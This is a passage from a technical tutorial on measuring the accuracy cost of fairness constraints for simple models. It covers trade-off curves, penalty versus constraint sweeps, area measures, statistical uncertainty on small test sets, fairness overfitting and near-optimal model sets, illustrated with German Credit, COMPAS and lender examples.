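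$$P(S,\,Y=0)\cdot\big|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_S\big| \;\le\; \gamma.$$

Here $P(S, Y=0)$ is the share of all people who are in subgroup $S$ and have a negative label, $\text{FPR}$ is the overall false positive rate, and $\text{FPR}_S$ is the false positive rate in the subgroup.

The solver adds constraints as needed instead of including all 56 million from the start. Whenever it finds a promising model, a second optimisation looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. If that violation is above γ, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues. In the experiments, it needed at most 47 constraints.

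Němeček and colleagues trained linear classifiers on five datasets from the 2018 census survey in California, using 10,000 people for training and 10,000 for testing. They set γ to 0.01 on four datasets and 0.005 on the fifth. They report a modest drop in accuracy compared with unconstrained models, and almost none on some datasets. On test data, the violations were slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. Training minimised an error measure that gives both labels equal weight, so the drop is not exactly the accuracy cost defined earlier.

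The classifiers are interpretable only if they use few features. With a penalty on the number of features, more than half the coefficients became zero, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The method could also train trees or rule sets, but the experiments did not include them.

The size weighting gives small subgroups little protection. With γ at 0.01, a subgroup whose members with negative labels make up 5% of the population can have a false positive rate up to 20 points above or below the average. If those members make up only 1%, the constraint allows any gap. Black women who reoffended make up about 3% of the COMPAS data, so a similar limit on false negatives would allow the false negative rate for Black women to differ from the average by up to about 33 points.

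## Calculating the accuracy cost from a trade-off curve

Each training run produces one model, with one accuracy and one disparity, so measuring the accuracy cost of fairness at several disparity tolerances takes many runs. The best of the resulting models form the trade-off curve, and the accuracy cost is the drop in accuracy along this curve as the tolerance tightens.

### The procedure

1. Fix the fairness measure and everything else that affects the result, such as the groups, the model class, the maximum size, the features and whether the model may use the sensitive attribute.
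2. Train the best model without a fairness limit and note its accuracy and disparity. Any tolerance above this disparity has no effect.
3. Train again at a series of tolerances below it. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use ten evenly spaced values between zero and the unconstrained disparity.
4. Drop dominated models. One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of the two.
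5. Take the most accurate remaining model whose disparity is within the stated tolerance, and subtract its accuracy from that of the unconstrained model.

Steps 4 and 5 should use different data. If an analyst drops dominated models according to their test results, as Wei and Niethammer did in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020), some models will remain only because they scored well on the test set by chance. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, choose the models on separate validation data and use the test set only to score them.

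Averaging across models can also lower the curve. Jo and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of all models in each 0.05-wide band of disparity. This average includes dominated models, so it is usually lower than the accuracy of the best model in the band.

### Sweeping the tolerance or the penalty weight

Some training methods accept only a penalty weight, so the analyst has to vary the weight in step 3 instead of the tolerance. This can skip models, as the lender's three trees showed earlier, and the skipped models can distort the measured cost. Suppose a program can choose among five rule lists of equal length:

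| Rule list | Accuracy | Disparity | Constraint sweep | Penalty sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 0.20 | found | found |
| B | 78.5% | 0.12 | found | skipped |
| C | 77.5% | 0.08 | found | skipped |
| D | 77.0% | 0.02 | found | found |
| E | 76.0% | 0.10 | dominated by C | dominated by C |

Setting a constraint's tolerance to the disparity of any of the first four lists yields that list. With a penalty weight of one sixth, error plus weighted disparity is 0.233 for A and D, 0.235 for B and 0.238 for C. Lower weights yield A and higher weights yield D, so no weight yields B or C.

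At a tolerance of 0.12, the constraint sweep gives a cost of 1.5 percentage points, which is the difference in accuracy between lists A and B. The penalty sweep gives 3 points, because D is the only list from that sweep within the tolerance. If every search finds its optimum, a penalty sweep can overstate the cost but never understate it.

In general, minimising a weighted sum reaches only the models on the convex envelope of the curve. On a plot of error against disparity, this is the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of minimising cos(x) while keeping sin(x) below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. With a limit of 0.6, the answer is cos(x) = 0.8. But minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) gives sin(x) = 1 for every weight c below 1, which breaks the limit. For every weight above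 1, it gives cos(x) = 1, the worst possible value.

Menon and Williamson proved that for measures that give each kind of error a fixed weight, the curve for all possible classifiers is convex. Their result allows classifiers that decide partly at random, which can fill the gaps between models. If the lender used list A for a random 56% of people and list D for the rest, the disparity would be 0.12 and the accuracy 78.7%, slightly better than list B. But two people with identical records could then receive different decisions, and a single list would not be enough to explain a decision.

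An analyst who has to work with weights can replace the sum with a maximum. Wei and Niethammer rescale error and disparity to run from 0 to 1 and then minimise

$$\max\{(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{error},\ \lambda\cdot\text{disparity}\}.$$

In the example, λ = 0.5 selects B and λ = 0.7 selects C. This method can also return a dominated model, so step 4 is still necessary. Wei and Niethammer advise against evenly spaced weights, which tend to produce clusters of similar models. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a version of this method to choose policies under two fairness measures at once, because a weighted sum would miss some of the best policies.

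The gaps are not always large. On Adult, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) obtained similar curves from a weighted sum and from a method that does not depend on convexity, although the weighted sum needed more settings to cover the curve. Small trees and rule lists probably have more gaps, because they change in larger steps than the neural networks used in those experiments.

Penalty sweeps can also waste many training runs. Jo and colleagues tried 100 settings of one weight-based method for the complex models, and most gave disparities at or near 1. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same problem outside fairness, where they needed seven training runs to find a penalty weight that removed about half of a neural network's parameters.

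### Three baselines

The next table uses invented figures for a simple model, such as a small tree, and a complex one, such as a random forest. Without a fairness limit, both have a disparity of 0.20. Always predicting the majority class gives 75% accuracy.

| Disparity | Simple model | Complex model | Cost of fairness, simple | Cost of fairness, complex | Price of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
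| 0.20 | 83% | 86% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 82.5% | 85% | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 81% | 83% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 79% | not reached | 4 | undefined | undefined |

At a disparity of 0.05, the fairness constraint lowers accuracy by 2 points for the simple model and 3 points for the complex model. Each drop is measured from the unconstrained model of the same class, which is the right comparison for a lender that has already chosen a kind of model.

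If the baseline is the best complex model, the fair simple model loses 5 points of accuracy, from 86% to 81%. This loss comes from both the fairness limit and the switch to a simple model, and the share due to each depends on which the lender does first. If the lender switches to the simple model first, accuracy falls by 3 points, then by another 2 when it imposes the fairness limit. If it first imposes the limit on the complex model, accuracy falls by 3 points, then by another 2 when it switches to the simple model. Fairness therefore accounts for 2 or 3 of the 5 points.

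Dividing the accuracy cost by the model's gain over the majority rule gives the share of its usefulness that is lost. Without a limit, the simple model is 8 points more accurate than the majority rule, and it loses 2 of those points, or 25%, under the limit. The complex model loses 3 of its 11 points, or 27%. That is 50% more points than the simple model loses, but nearly the same share of the gain. At a disparity of 0.01, the simple model has lost half of its gain.

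This share matters most when comparing datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the percentage of people with the more common label in each dataset: 54.5% on COMPAS, 70.0% on German Credit, 75.2% on Adult and 87.3% on Bank, a dataset for predicting which customers will subscribe to a bank's product. A model with 90% accuracy on Bank is only 2.7 points better than the majority rule, so a cost of 2 points removes about three quarters of its gain. For a model with 68% accuracy on COMPAS, the same cost removes about 15% of the gain.

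The fair rule lists that Aïvodji and colleagues published in 2019 look worse by this standard. They lose 2.8 points on Adult, which is about 36% of the unconstrained list's gain. On COMPAS they lose 9 points, which is about two thirds of the gain if the majority share in that smaller sample was also close to 54.5%.

The majority rule also provides a minimum standard for any fairness method, because a lender can always reduce disparity by ignoring its model for some people and applying the rule to them instead. Fairea, a benchmarking tool that Chen and colleagues used, replaces a random share of the original predictions with the majority label and records the resulting accuracy and disparity. Replacing 75% of the simple model's predictions would reduce its disparity from 0.20 to 0.05 and its accuracy to 77%. The constrained simple model has 81% accuracy at the same disparity, 4 points higher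 than random replacement.

*Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) describes how Fairea classifies the results. A method that improves fairness but loses some performance is "good" if it does better than the random replacements and "bad" otherwise. A method that makes both worse is "lose-lose", which Chen and colleagues found in 25% of the cases they studied.

In the table, the price of interpretability falls from 3 points to 2 as the limit tightens and is undefined at 0.01, so an average such as Jo and colleagues' 4.2 points would omit that row. Randomly replacing 80% of the complex model's predictions at 0.05 could fill the gap. This would give a disparity of 0.01 with 76.6% accuracy, and a better training method might achieve much higher accuracy.

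### The Price of Fairness as a ratio

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, measure the cost as a ratio of losses, which they call the Price of Fairness. If $f^*$ is the best unconstrained model, then

$$\text{PoF}(\alpha) = \frac{\min_f\ \text{loss}(f)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \text{disparity}(f) \le \alpha\cdot\text{disparity}(f^*)}{\text{loss}(f^*)}.$$

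The price of fairness is 1 when α is 1, and it stays the same or rises as α falls. Berk and colleagues use mean squared error as the loss and measure disparity by comparing predictions for pairs of people from different groups who had similar outcomes. Their published values therefore do not apply to demographic parity or equalized odds.

The same formula works when the loss is the share of wrong predictions. In the table, a disparity of 0.05 is a quarter of the original 0.20, so α is 0.25. The simple model's error rises from 17% to 19%, so the formula gives 1.12, or 12% more mistakes. The complex model's error rises from 14% to 17%, which gives 1.21, or 21% more mistakes.

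A ratio and a difference in percentage points can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a fairness constraint raises one model's error from 5% to 7% and another's from 30% to 34%. The first has the higher Price of Fairness, 1.40 against 1.13, but the second makes 40 additional mistakes per thousand people and the first only 20. Even a small increase in error can produce a large ratio if the model was very accurate to begin with. The difference in points is easier to use when deciding whether the additional mistakes are acceptable.

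The disparity limit in the formula is also relative to the unconstrained model's disparity. With α at 0.5, a model that starts at a disparity of 0.20 has to reach 0.10, while a model that starts at 0.04 has to reach 0.02. Berk and colleagues warn that one case can have a higher price than another even if its disparity is lower both before and after the constraint. If the legal limit were a disparity of 0.05, the second model would already comply and its accuracy cost would be zero, whatever its price at α = 0.5. Comparing a published Price of Fairness with a cost in points therefore requires first converting α into an actual disparity.

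### Averages and areas

A single number for the whole curve is convenient when comparing many methods, but it depends on which part of the curve it covers. Averaging each model's costs over all the limits it met in the table gives 2.2 points for the simple model and 2.0 for the complex one, even though the complex model lost more at both of the limits they shared. The simple model's average is higher only because it also met the 0.01 limit, where it lost 4 points. Over the two shared limits, the averages are 1.25 points for the simple model and 2.0 for the complex one.

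Xian and colleagues avoid this problem by using the area between the trade-off curve and the majority rule. Let $T(u)$ be the accuracy at disparity $u$, $b$ the accuracy of the majority rule and $v$ the highest disparity that counts. The score is

$$\frac{\int_0^v (v-u)^{\gamma}\,\max(0,\,T(u)-b)\,du}{\int_0^v (v-u)^{\gamma}\,(1-b)\,du}.$$

The score is 0 for a method that never does better than the majority rule and 1 for a method that is always right. A positive γ gives more weight to low disparities. Without this weighting, an accurate but unfair method could get a high score. Xian and colleagues set γ to 1 and $v$ to the disparity of the most accurate model in the comparison.

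With these settings, $v$ is 0.20 for the models in the table. The complex model scores 0.28 and the simple one 0.24. If the lender cannot use a model with a disparity above 0.05 and sets $v$ to 0.05, the simple model scores 0.15 and the complex one 0.11. The ranking reverses although neither model has changed, so the cutoff should be based on the highest disparity the user would accept.

Calculating the area also means assuming straight lines between neighbouring models, and between the fairest model and the majority rule at zero disparity. At a disparity of 0.07, the line for the simple model gives an accuracy of 81.6%, but the most accurate simple model within that limit has 81%. The lender could reach 81.6% only by choosing at random between two models.

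A common alternative is the hypervolume, which is the area between the curve and a fixed bad result, called the reference point. It excludes any area that would be gained by interpolating between models. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) used a reference point chosen to favour fairness, because the fairness loss was harder to optimise. When Sakata and Fukuchi moved their reference point over a wide range, the rankings hardly changed, but that may not be true of other experiments.

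Sakata and Fukuchi also report an inverted hypervolume, measured from the ideal corner of high accuracy and no disparity. It gets larger when a method returns poor models. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the rival method FairBiNN beat theirs by an average of 0.03 on hypervolume but lost by 0.16 on inverted hypervolume. FairBiNN's best models were better, but it also produced more bad ones. The ordinary hypervolume is more relevant to an analyst who follows the procedure above, because that procedure discards dominated models.

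*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) points out that hypervolume does not isolate the improvement in fairness at equal performance, and adds a measure that compares fairness at each performance level both methods reach. If the user already has a fairness tolerance in mind, the accuracy at that tolerance is more informative than any area measure.

### When positives are rare

Accuracy counts every person equally, so when few people have a positive label, it depends mostly on the others. According to *NeuFair* (2024), predicting a negative label for everyone in the Bank data gives 88% accuracy without finding a single subscriber. A fairness constraint can push a model towards such predictions at little cost in accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a positive label:

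| | Unconstrained model | Constrained model | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found, of 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Negatives wrongly flagged, of 900 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Precision | 62.5% | 66.7% | undefined |

Accuracy falls by only 1 point, but the constrained model misses 30 people whom the unconstrained model finds. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, falls by 13.9 points. The majority rule always has a balanced accuracy of 50%, which makes balanced accuracy easier to compare across datasets.

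AUC can hide the cost completely, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. If a lender reaches parity by giving each group its own threshold, the original scores and their AUC stay the same, however many decisions change. For a rule list or rule set that outputs only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy if ties count as half. AUC is therefore most useful for scoring systems whose users rely on the ranking.

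Precision is the share of flagged people who are positive. It rises in the example because the constrained model flags 30 people instead of 80. Comparing the two models' precision is fair only if both flag the same number of people. This is natural when a programme offers a fixed number of places, *k*, to the people with the highest scores.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani used precision among the top *k* for this reason in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020). In Johnson County, Kansas, a mental health programme could reach 500 people at risk of returning to jail, and 12% of the population it considered were booked into jail within the period. When the researchers equalised true positive rates across racial groups, precision fell by less than 1 point, so the programme would have reached at most four fewer people who needed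 it.

Rodolfa and colleagues note that for a fixed *k* and dataset, precision also determines accuracy. If $P$ of $n$ people are positive and the precision is $p$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{k + P - 2kp}{n}.$$

Precision and accuracy rank models in the same order, but a fairness constraint can lower one much more than the other. When a model fills 500 places from a population of 10,000, a 1-point fall in precision lowers accuracy by only 0.1 of a point.

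Whether a study finds an accuracy cost can depend on the performance measure it uses. In 2022, Chen and colleagues applied 17 fairness methods to eight prediction tasks and scored them with 11 performance measures. The share of cases with a significant loss of performance ranged from 42% to 66%, depending on the measure.

More recent work measures the value of decisions to the organisation instead of their accuracy. For example, a lender that earns one unit from a repaid loan and loses four on a default maximises its expected profit by approving only people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that the best trade-offs for any such value still come from a separate threshold for each group. Under some fairness measures, however, the best rule may favour people with a lower chance of success.

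The unconstrained model has to be the best model on the chosen measure. When positives are rare, a tree that minimises the number of mistakes may find very few of them. If the analyst then scores it by balanced accuracy, a fairness constraint that makes the tree flag more people can appear to improve performance. Training both models for balanced accuracy would remove this false improvement and show the actual cost.

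## Checking the cost and the fairness on unseen data

A fairness constraint guarantees its tolerance only on the training data. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Improving fairness generalization through a sample-robust optimization method*, trained FairCORELS rule lists with a demographic parity tolerance of 0.01. On COMPAS, the lists had an average disparity of 0.009 on the training data and 0.034 on unseen data. An analyst who used these lists to report the accuracy lost under a 0.01 tolerance would be describing lists that probably exceed that tolerance on unseen data.

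### Why a model can miss the tolerance

The search causes part of the problem. The program compares many lists, and some meet the tolerance only because of who happened to be in the training data. If one of these is more accurate than the lists that are really fair, the program picks it. Ferry and colleagues call this overfitting of the fairness constraint.

The rest comes from chance in the new data. A list that flags the same share of both groups in the population will flag slightly different shares in a sample. Disparity is an absolute value, so these differences do not average to zero. For example, if a test set has 600 people in one group and 400 in the other, a list that flags a third of each group in the population will have an average measured disparity of 0.024. The COMPAS test sets were probably about this size, so much of the 0.034 may be noise.

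Small groups make both problems worse, because each person has more effect on the group's rate. Ferry and colleagues measure how fragile a model's fairness is by the smallest share of people whose removal would make the disparity exceed the tolerance. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants and approves exactly half of each group, and the tolerance is 0.05. If each group has 100 people, pushing the disparity above 0.05 requires removing at least 10 applicants. If the groups have 160 and 40 people, removing four refused applicants from the smaller group is enough.

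### How precise a test set of 250 people is

A test set of one quarter of German Credit has 250 people. About a fifth of them, or 50, are in the younger group. If the model approves about 70% of each group, the standard error of the demographic parity gap (the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} = 0.072.$$

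Equal opportunity and equalized odds use only some of these people, which usually makes them less precise. The next table assumes that 30 of the younger people and 145 of the older ones have good credit.

| Measure | People counted | Assumed rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 250 | 75% | 2.7 points |
| Gap in approval rates | 50 and 200 | 70% | 7.2 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 30 and 145 | 80% | 8.0 points |
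| Gap in false positive rates | 20 and 55 | 50% | 13.1 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. A measured parity disparity of 0.05 is therefore compatible with any true disparity from zero to about 0.19, and a measured accuracy of 75% with any true accuracy from about 70% to 80%. A single split of this size cannot show whether a model meets a tolerance of 0.05 or whether enforcing fairness lowers accuracy by 2 points.

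The younger group causes most of the uncertainty in the parity gap. Adding 50 younger people to the test set would reduce the standard error to 5.6 points, while adding 200 older people would reduce it only to 6.9. Reducing it to 1 point with the same mix of ages would require a test set of about 13,000 people.

### Testing both models on the same people

An analyst can measure the accuracy cost more precisely than either model's accuracy by testing the constrained and unconstrained models on the same people. Testing them on two different sets of 250 people gives a standard error of about 3.9 points for the difference in accuracy. When the analyst uses the same 250 people for both, the difference depends only on the people for whom the models' predictions differ, and exactly one model is right about each of them.

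Suppose an unconstrained tree and a constrained tree are tested on the same 250 people and disagree about 25 of them. The unconstrained tree is right about 15 of the 25 and the constrained tree about 10, so the measured accuracy cost is 5 people in 250, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements divided by the number of people, here 5/250, or 2 points. This is about half what it would be with separate test sets, but the 95% interval still runs from about −2 to 6 points. With 1,000 people and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be 1 point, just enough to distinguish a cost of 2 points from zero.

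### Repeating the split

The result from a single split also depends on luck in the training data, since a slight change in the records may change the first question in a small tree. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, measured the combined effect by running several fairness methods on five datasets, each with ten random splits into two thirds for training and one third for testing. The fairness measures varied surprisingly from split to split, which they believed was a new finding. They concluded that fairness methods might be more brittle than people had thought.

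Their design changes the training data and the test data together, so it cannot show how much of the variation comes from the methods. The smallest dataset covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, which leaves about 40 people for testing. Even if they were split into two groups of 20 and a fixed model predicted promotion for half of each group, the standard error of the parity gap would be 16 percentage points. To measure how much the model itself changes, an analyst can retrain it on different samples and score every version on the same test set.

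Other researchers have seen the same instability. *FairPrep* (2019) could not directly reproduce the results of Friedler and colleagues but found a similar level of variability. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, warns that small changes in how the data is split or prepared can significantly change results. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, tried to stabilise eight fairness methods by combining many models, but such an ensemble is harder to read than one small tree.

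Averaging over repeated random splits makes the result depend less on any one split, but the splits are not independent because they reuse the same people. With 75/25 splits, two training sets share on average three quarters of their people, and two test sets share a quarter. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) used ten random 70/30 splits and then a significance test that assumes independent results. With such a test, a difference can come out as significant when it is due to the particular people in the dataset. For example, the standard error calculated under this assumption from 10,000 splits of German Credit would be tiny, although the dataset has only 1,000 people.

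A common correction for $k$ random splits multiplies the variance between splits by

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\text{test size}}{\text{training size}}$$

instead of by $1/k$. For ten splits of 75% and 25%, this makes the standard error about twice as large. The correction is approximate, but it stops the uncertainty from shrinking towards zero as the analyst adds splits.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. Each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, as in the original FairCORELS experiments, so a comparison of two models on German Credit covers all 1,000 people. However, the training sets still overlap, and the result is the average accuracy cost over five pairs of models, not the cost for the one pair the lender will use.

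### Choosing a model and scoring it on different data

Choosing models from a sweep by their test results can hide the whole accuracy cost. Suppose an analyst trains ten constrained trees, each with a true accuracy of about 72%, and any two of them give different predictions for 10% of people. On a test set of 250 people, the best of the ten will score about 74% on average. If a single unconstrained tree has a true accuracy of 74%, the real cost of 2 percentage points will look like roughly zero.

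The same thing happens with disparity. When the standard error is 7 points, some trees will appear to meet a tight tolerance by chance, and an analyst who keeps only those trees will report a disparity that is too low.

On German Credit, the analyst could avoid both problems by training on 500 people, using 250 others (the validation set) to choose a tree for each tolerance, and scoring the chosen trees on the last 250 (the test set). The chosen trees' validation scores are too good on average, but their test scores are not, as long as the analyst does not choose again after seeing them. If the dataset is too small to split three ways, the analyst can use cross-validation and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of model, within each training set.

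The unconstrained model also needs as much tuning as the constrained one. *FairPrep* criticises Friedler and colleagues for tuning the fairness methods but leaving the baseline models at their default settings. An untuned baseline can make the accuracy cost look too small, just as a weak search can.

### Training for fairness on new people

An analyst can build a margin for error into training instead of only checking the disparity afterwards. Ferry and colleagues do this by requiring a rule list's disparity to stay within the tolerance even if some people had been missing from the training data. Their exact version starts with the ordinary constraint and retrains repeatedly, each time allowing for more missing people. It can stop once the disparity on a validation set is within the tolerance, or continue until the only list that meets the requirement makes the same prediction for everyone.

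The tests used four datasets and five-fold cross-validation, and the lists did not use the sensitive attribute. The table gives test accuracy and test disparity for a demographic parity tolerance of 0.01. With the ordinary constraint, the average training disparity was between 0.008 and 0.010 on every dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary constraint | Stopped by validation set | Last list before a constant prediction |
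|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78.2%, 0.013 | 77.1%, 0.006 | 75.5%, 0.004 |
| COMPAS | 56.9%, 0.034 | 54.2%, 0.016 | 53.2%, 0.003 |
| Default | 80.1%, 0.014 | 79.8%, 0.010 | 78.1%, 0.002 |
| Bank | 89.3%, 0.010 | 89.4%, 0.008 | 89.1%, 0.004 |

On Adult, bringing the average test disparity within the tolerance lowered accuracy by a further 1.1 points. Part of this loss may come from holding out a validation set, which left fewer people for training. On COMPAS, the validation version lost 2.7 points and still missed the tolerance on average. The most robust lists met the tolerance on all four datasets, but on Adult such a list is barely more accurate than the majority rule, which classifies 75% of people correctly.

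A simpler version draws 10 or 30 random subsets of the training data and accepts a list only if it meets the tolerance on the full training set and on every subset. This adds little computing time because the program checks the subsets only when a list is about to become the new best. Under equal opportunity, these lists looked worse on the training data but better on test data at low disparities, and some reached test disparities that ordinary FairCORELS never reached. Ferry and colleagues used the test results to choose the best points from 147 tolerances, so all the curves probably look too good. The comparison between methods is more reliable because they chose each method's points in the same way.

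They also compared the random subsets with a method that checks the constraint on separate validation data during training, this time using small neural networks. On COMPAS, the constraint allowed no group's true positive rate to exceed the overall rate by more than 5 points:

| Training method | Test error | Amount above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 32.8% | 2.5 points |
| Separate validation data | 35.2% | 0.1 points |
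| 30 random subsets | 32.6% | none |

With a different training algorithm, the subsets worked less well and left the networks 1.5 points above the limit, compared with 0.5 points for separate validation data. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, which evens out chance variation in training. But all the runs used the same 2,038 test people, so the figures could still be affected by who happened to be in the test set.

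Laakom et al. (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, prove upper bounds on the gap between training and test disparity, and report that these bounds are tight across a range of fairness methods. The bounds depend on how much information the trained model contains about its training data. By this reasoning, a very small tree should overfit its fairness constraint less than a large model, because the search has fewer trees to choose from.

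### A confidence band for the trade-off curve

In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) show that a curve of disparity against accuracy can mislead if it has no error bars. They scored one COMPAS model on two different draws of test data. Between accuracies of 62% and 66%, one draw gave clearly higher disparities than the other. Someone who saw only the curves might have concluded that one came from a worse training method.

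Their remedy is a confidence band for the lowest disparity that a class of models can reach at each accuracy. Unlike the best possible curve from soft labels, which covers every conceivable classifier, the band is about one model class. The upper edge works as follows:

1. Set aside some people who play no part in training. Taufiq and colleagues used 10% of each dataset.
2. Score a trained model on these people.
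3. Find a value that the model's true accuracy exceeds with 97.5% confidence, and a value that its true disparity stays below with 97.5% confidence.
4. Conclude with 95% confidence that some model in the class reaches at least that accuracy with at most that disparity.

If a tree has a measured accuracy of 74% and a disparity of 0.05 on the 250 people from German Credit, the usual normal approximation lets the analyst say only that some tree is at least 68.6% accurate with a disparity of at most 0.19. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the four methods that Taufiq and colleagues tried, avoids the approximation but gives wider intervals. With 250 people, its two-sided 95% interval for accuracy extends 8.6 points in each direction, compared with about 5.4 for the approximation.

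The upper edge is valid even if the model is poorly trained, since a better model could only reach a lower disparity. The lower edge is harder to establish because it also depends on the unknown distance between the model and the best one in its class. Taufiq and colleagues estimate this distance by training two more models and lowering the edge if either does better. They also prove that the distance shrinks as the training data grow, provided that the model has the lowest training disparity for its accuracy. An exact tree search that runs to completion can satisfy this condition, but a neural network may not.

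They used the band to judge existing fairness methods on tabular, image and text data. For adversarial training, 45% of the results were above the band, so the method was probably worse than necessary. The figure was 21% for a widely used method that reduces fair training to a series of ordinary training problems, and 3% for the best of the published methods. At most 3% of any method's results fell below the band. All the models were neural networks, so the percentages do not apply to trees or rule lists, although the procedure for the upper edge does.

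The 95% confidence applies to a single point on the curve, chosen without looking at the held-out data. If an analyst looks at the whole band and then picks the best-looking point, the confidence for that point is below 95%.

### How estimation error affects the curve and each group

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which they revised in October 2026, prove how closely limited data can reproduce a whole curve. They study linear regression with one model for two groups, red and blue. Disparity is the difference between the groups' average squared errors, and each point on the curve minimises a weighted average of the two errors. Let $d$ be the number of features, $n_g$ the number of training people in group $g$, and $p$ a small probability of failure. With probability of about $1-p$, the two groups' true errors under the fitted model differ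 from those at the intended point by at most

$$C\sum_{g}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(8/p)}{n_g}}+\frac{d+\log(8/p)}{n_g}\right)$$

at every point on the curve at once. The guarantee therefore still holds if the analyst chooses a point after looking at all the fitted models. In large samples the square root dominates, so halving the bound takes four times as many people in both groups. With 150 younger and 600 older people in the training data, the younger group contributes about twice as much to the bound as the older one. The constant $C$ depends on features of the population that the analyst does not know, so the formula describes how the error shrinks but does not give a usable margin for a particular dataset.

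The error can also fall unevenly on the groups. At the intended point, a small change in the model helps one group and harms the other by amounts that almost cancel in the weighted average. For example, limited data might raise the red group's error by 3 units and lower the blue group's by 2.8. With equal weights, the average rises by only 0.1 despite the large shift between the groups. Fallah and colleagues prove that the loss in the weighted average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the shift between groups can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In one version of their model, a given group does better than intended in nearly half of all large samples, but the two groups can never both do so in the same sample.

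The average error can rise more in one group than in the other even when both groups are the same size. In simulations with 30 people per group and 15 features, it rose more in the group whose features varied more. When the features varied equally but the groups had 50 and 30 people, it rose by about the same amount in both, because the groups shared one model.

The best way to divide a data-collection budget between two groups depends on how differently the features predict the outcome in each. If the relationship is the same in both groups, the analyst should collect more data on the group with the greater weight, noisier outcomes or more varied features. The more the relationship differs, the closer the best division comes to equal numbers, unless the analyst already knows how the features vary and correlate within each group.

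Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression, which suggests these effects also matter for scoring systems. Their proofs do not cover decision trees or rule lists. For these models, an analyst can retrain on repeated samples and record each group's error separately. Overall accuracy may hardly change if one group's errors rise while the other's fall.

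## Finding fairer simple models of nearly equal accuracy

The same trade-off curve also shows how far the disparity can fall for a given loss of accuracy. The most accurate of the five rule lists compared earlier has 80% accuracy and a disparity of 0.20. A lender willing to lose only one percentage point of accuracy would have to keep this list, because the next list on the curve is 1.5 points less accurate. Losing 1.5 points lowers the disparity to 0.12, and losing 3 points lowers it to 0.02.

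### The near-optimal set

The near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, contains every model of a class $F$ whose error is within a margin ε of the error of the best model $f^*$:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

Researchers define the margin in different ways. Suppose the best model misclassifies 20% of people and the majority rule misclassifies 30%. A margin of 5 percentage points admits models with up to 25% error. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative margin, so 5% would admit models with up to 21% error, ignoring the paper's penalty for tree size. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin as a share of the gap between the best model's error and the majority rule's, so 5% would admit models with up to 20.5% error.

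Models with almost equal error can still disagree about many people. When two yes-or-no models disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model has an error rate of $e$, another model in the set has an error rate of at most $e + \epsilon$, so the two can disagree about up to $2e + \epsilon$ of all people. This limit is half of all people if $e$ is 25% and the margin $\epsilon$ is zero, and it falls to $\epsilon$ if the best model makes no mistakes.

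The disparity changes when these disagreements affect the groups unevenly. Suppose 300 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are in group B, and 30 of the 300 have an even chance of repaying. Approving those 30 instead of refusing them leaves the expected number of mistakes unchanged but raises group B's approval rate by 10 percentage points. Small trees allow fewer such changes than large ones because they have fewer leaves, and each change applies to everyone in a leaf.

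### Listing the models or optimising the disparity

One way to search the near-optimal set is to list every model in it and then calculate each one's disparity. Algorithms can list these models for decision trees, rule lists and rule sets. SORTD, a program by Arslan and colleagues, lists decision trees from best to worst by score, which is the error plus a penalty per leaf. For each possible first question, it keeps the left and right subtrees in order of score. The best tree combines the best subtree from each side, and the next one replaces one of the two with the second-best subtree from that side. If the left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32, the combined trees score 0.20, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.72, in that order.

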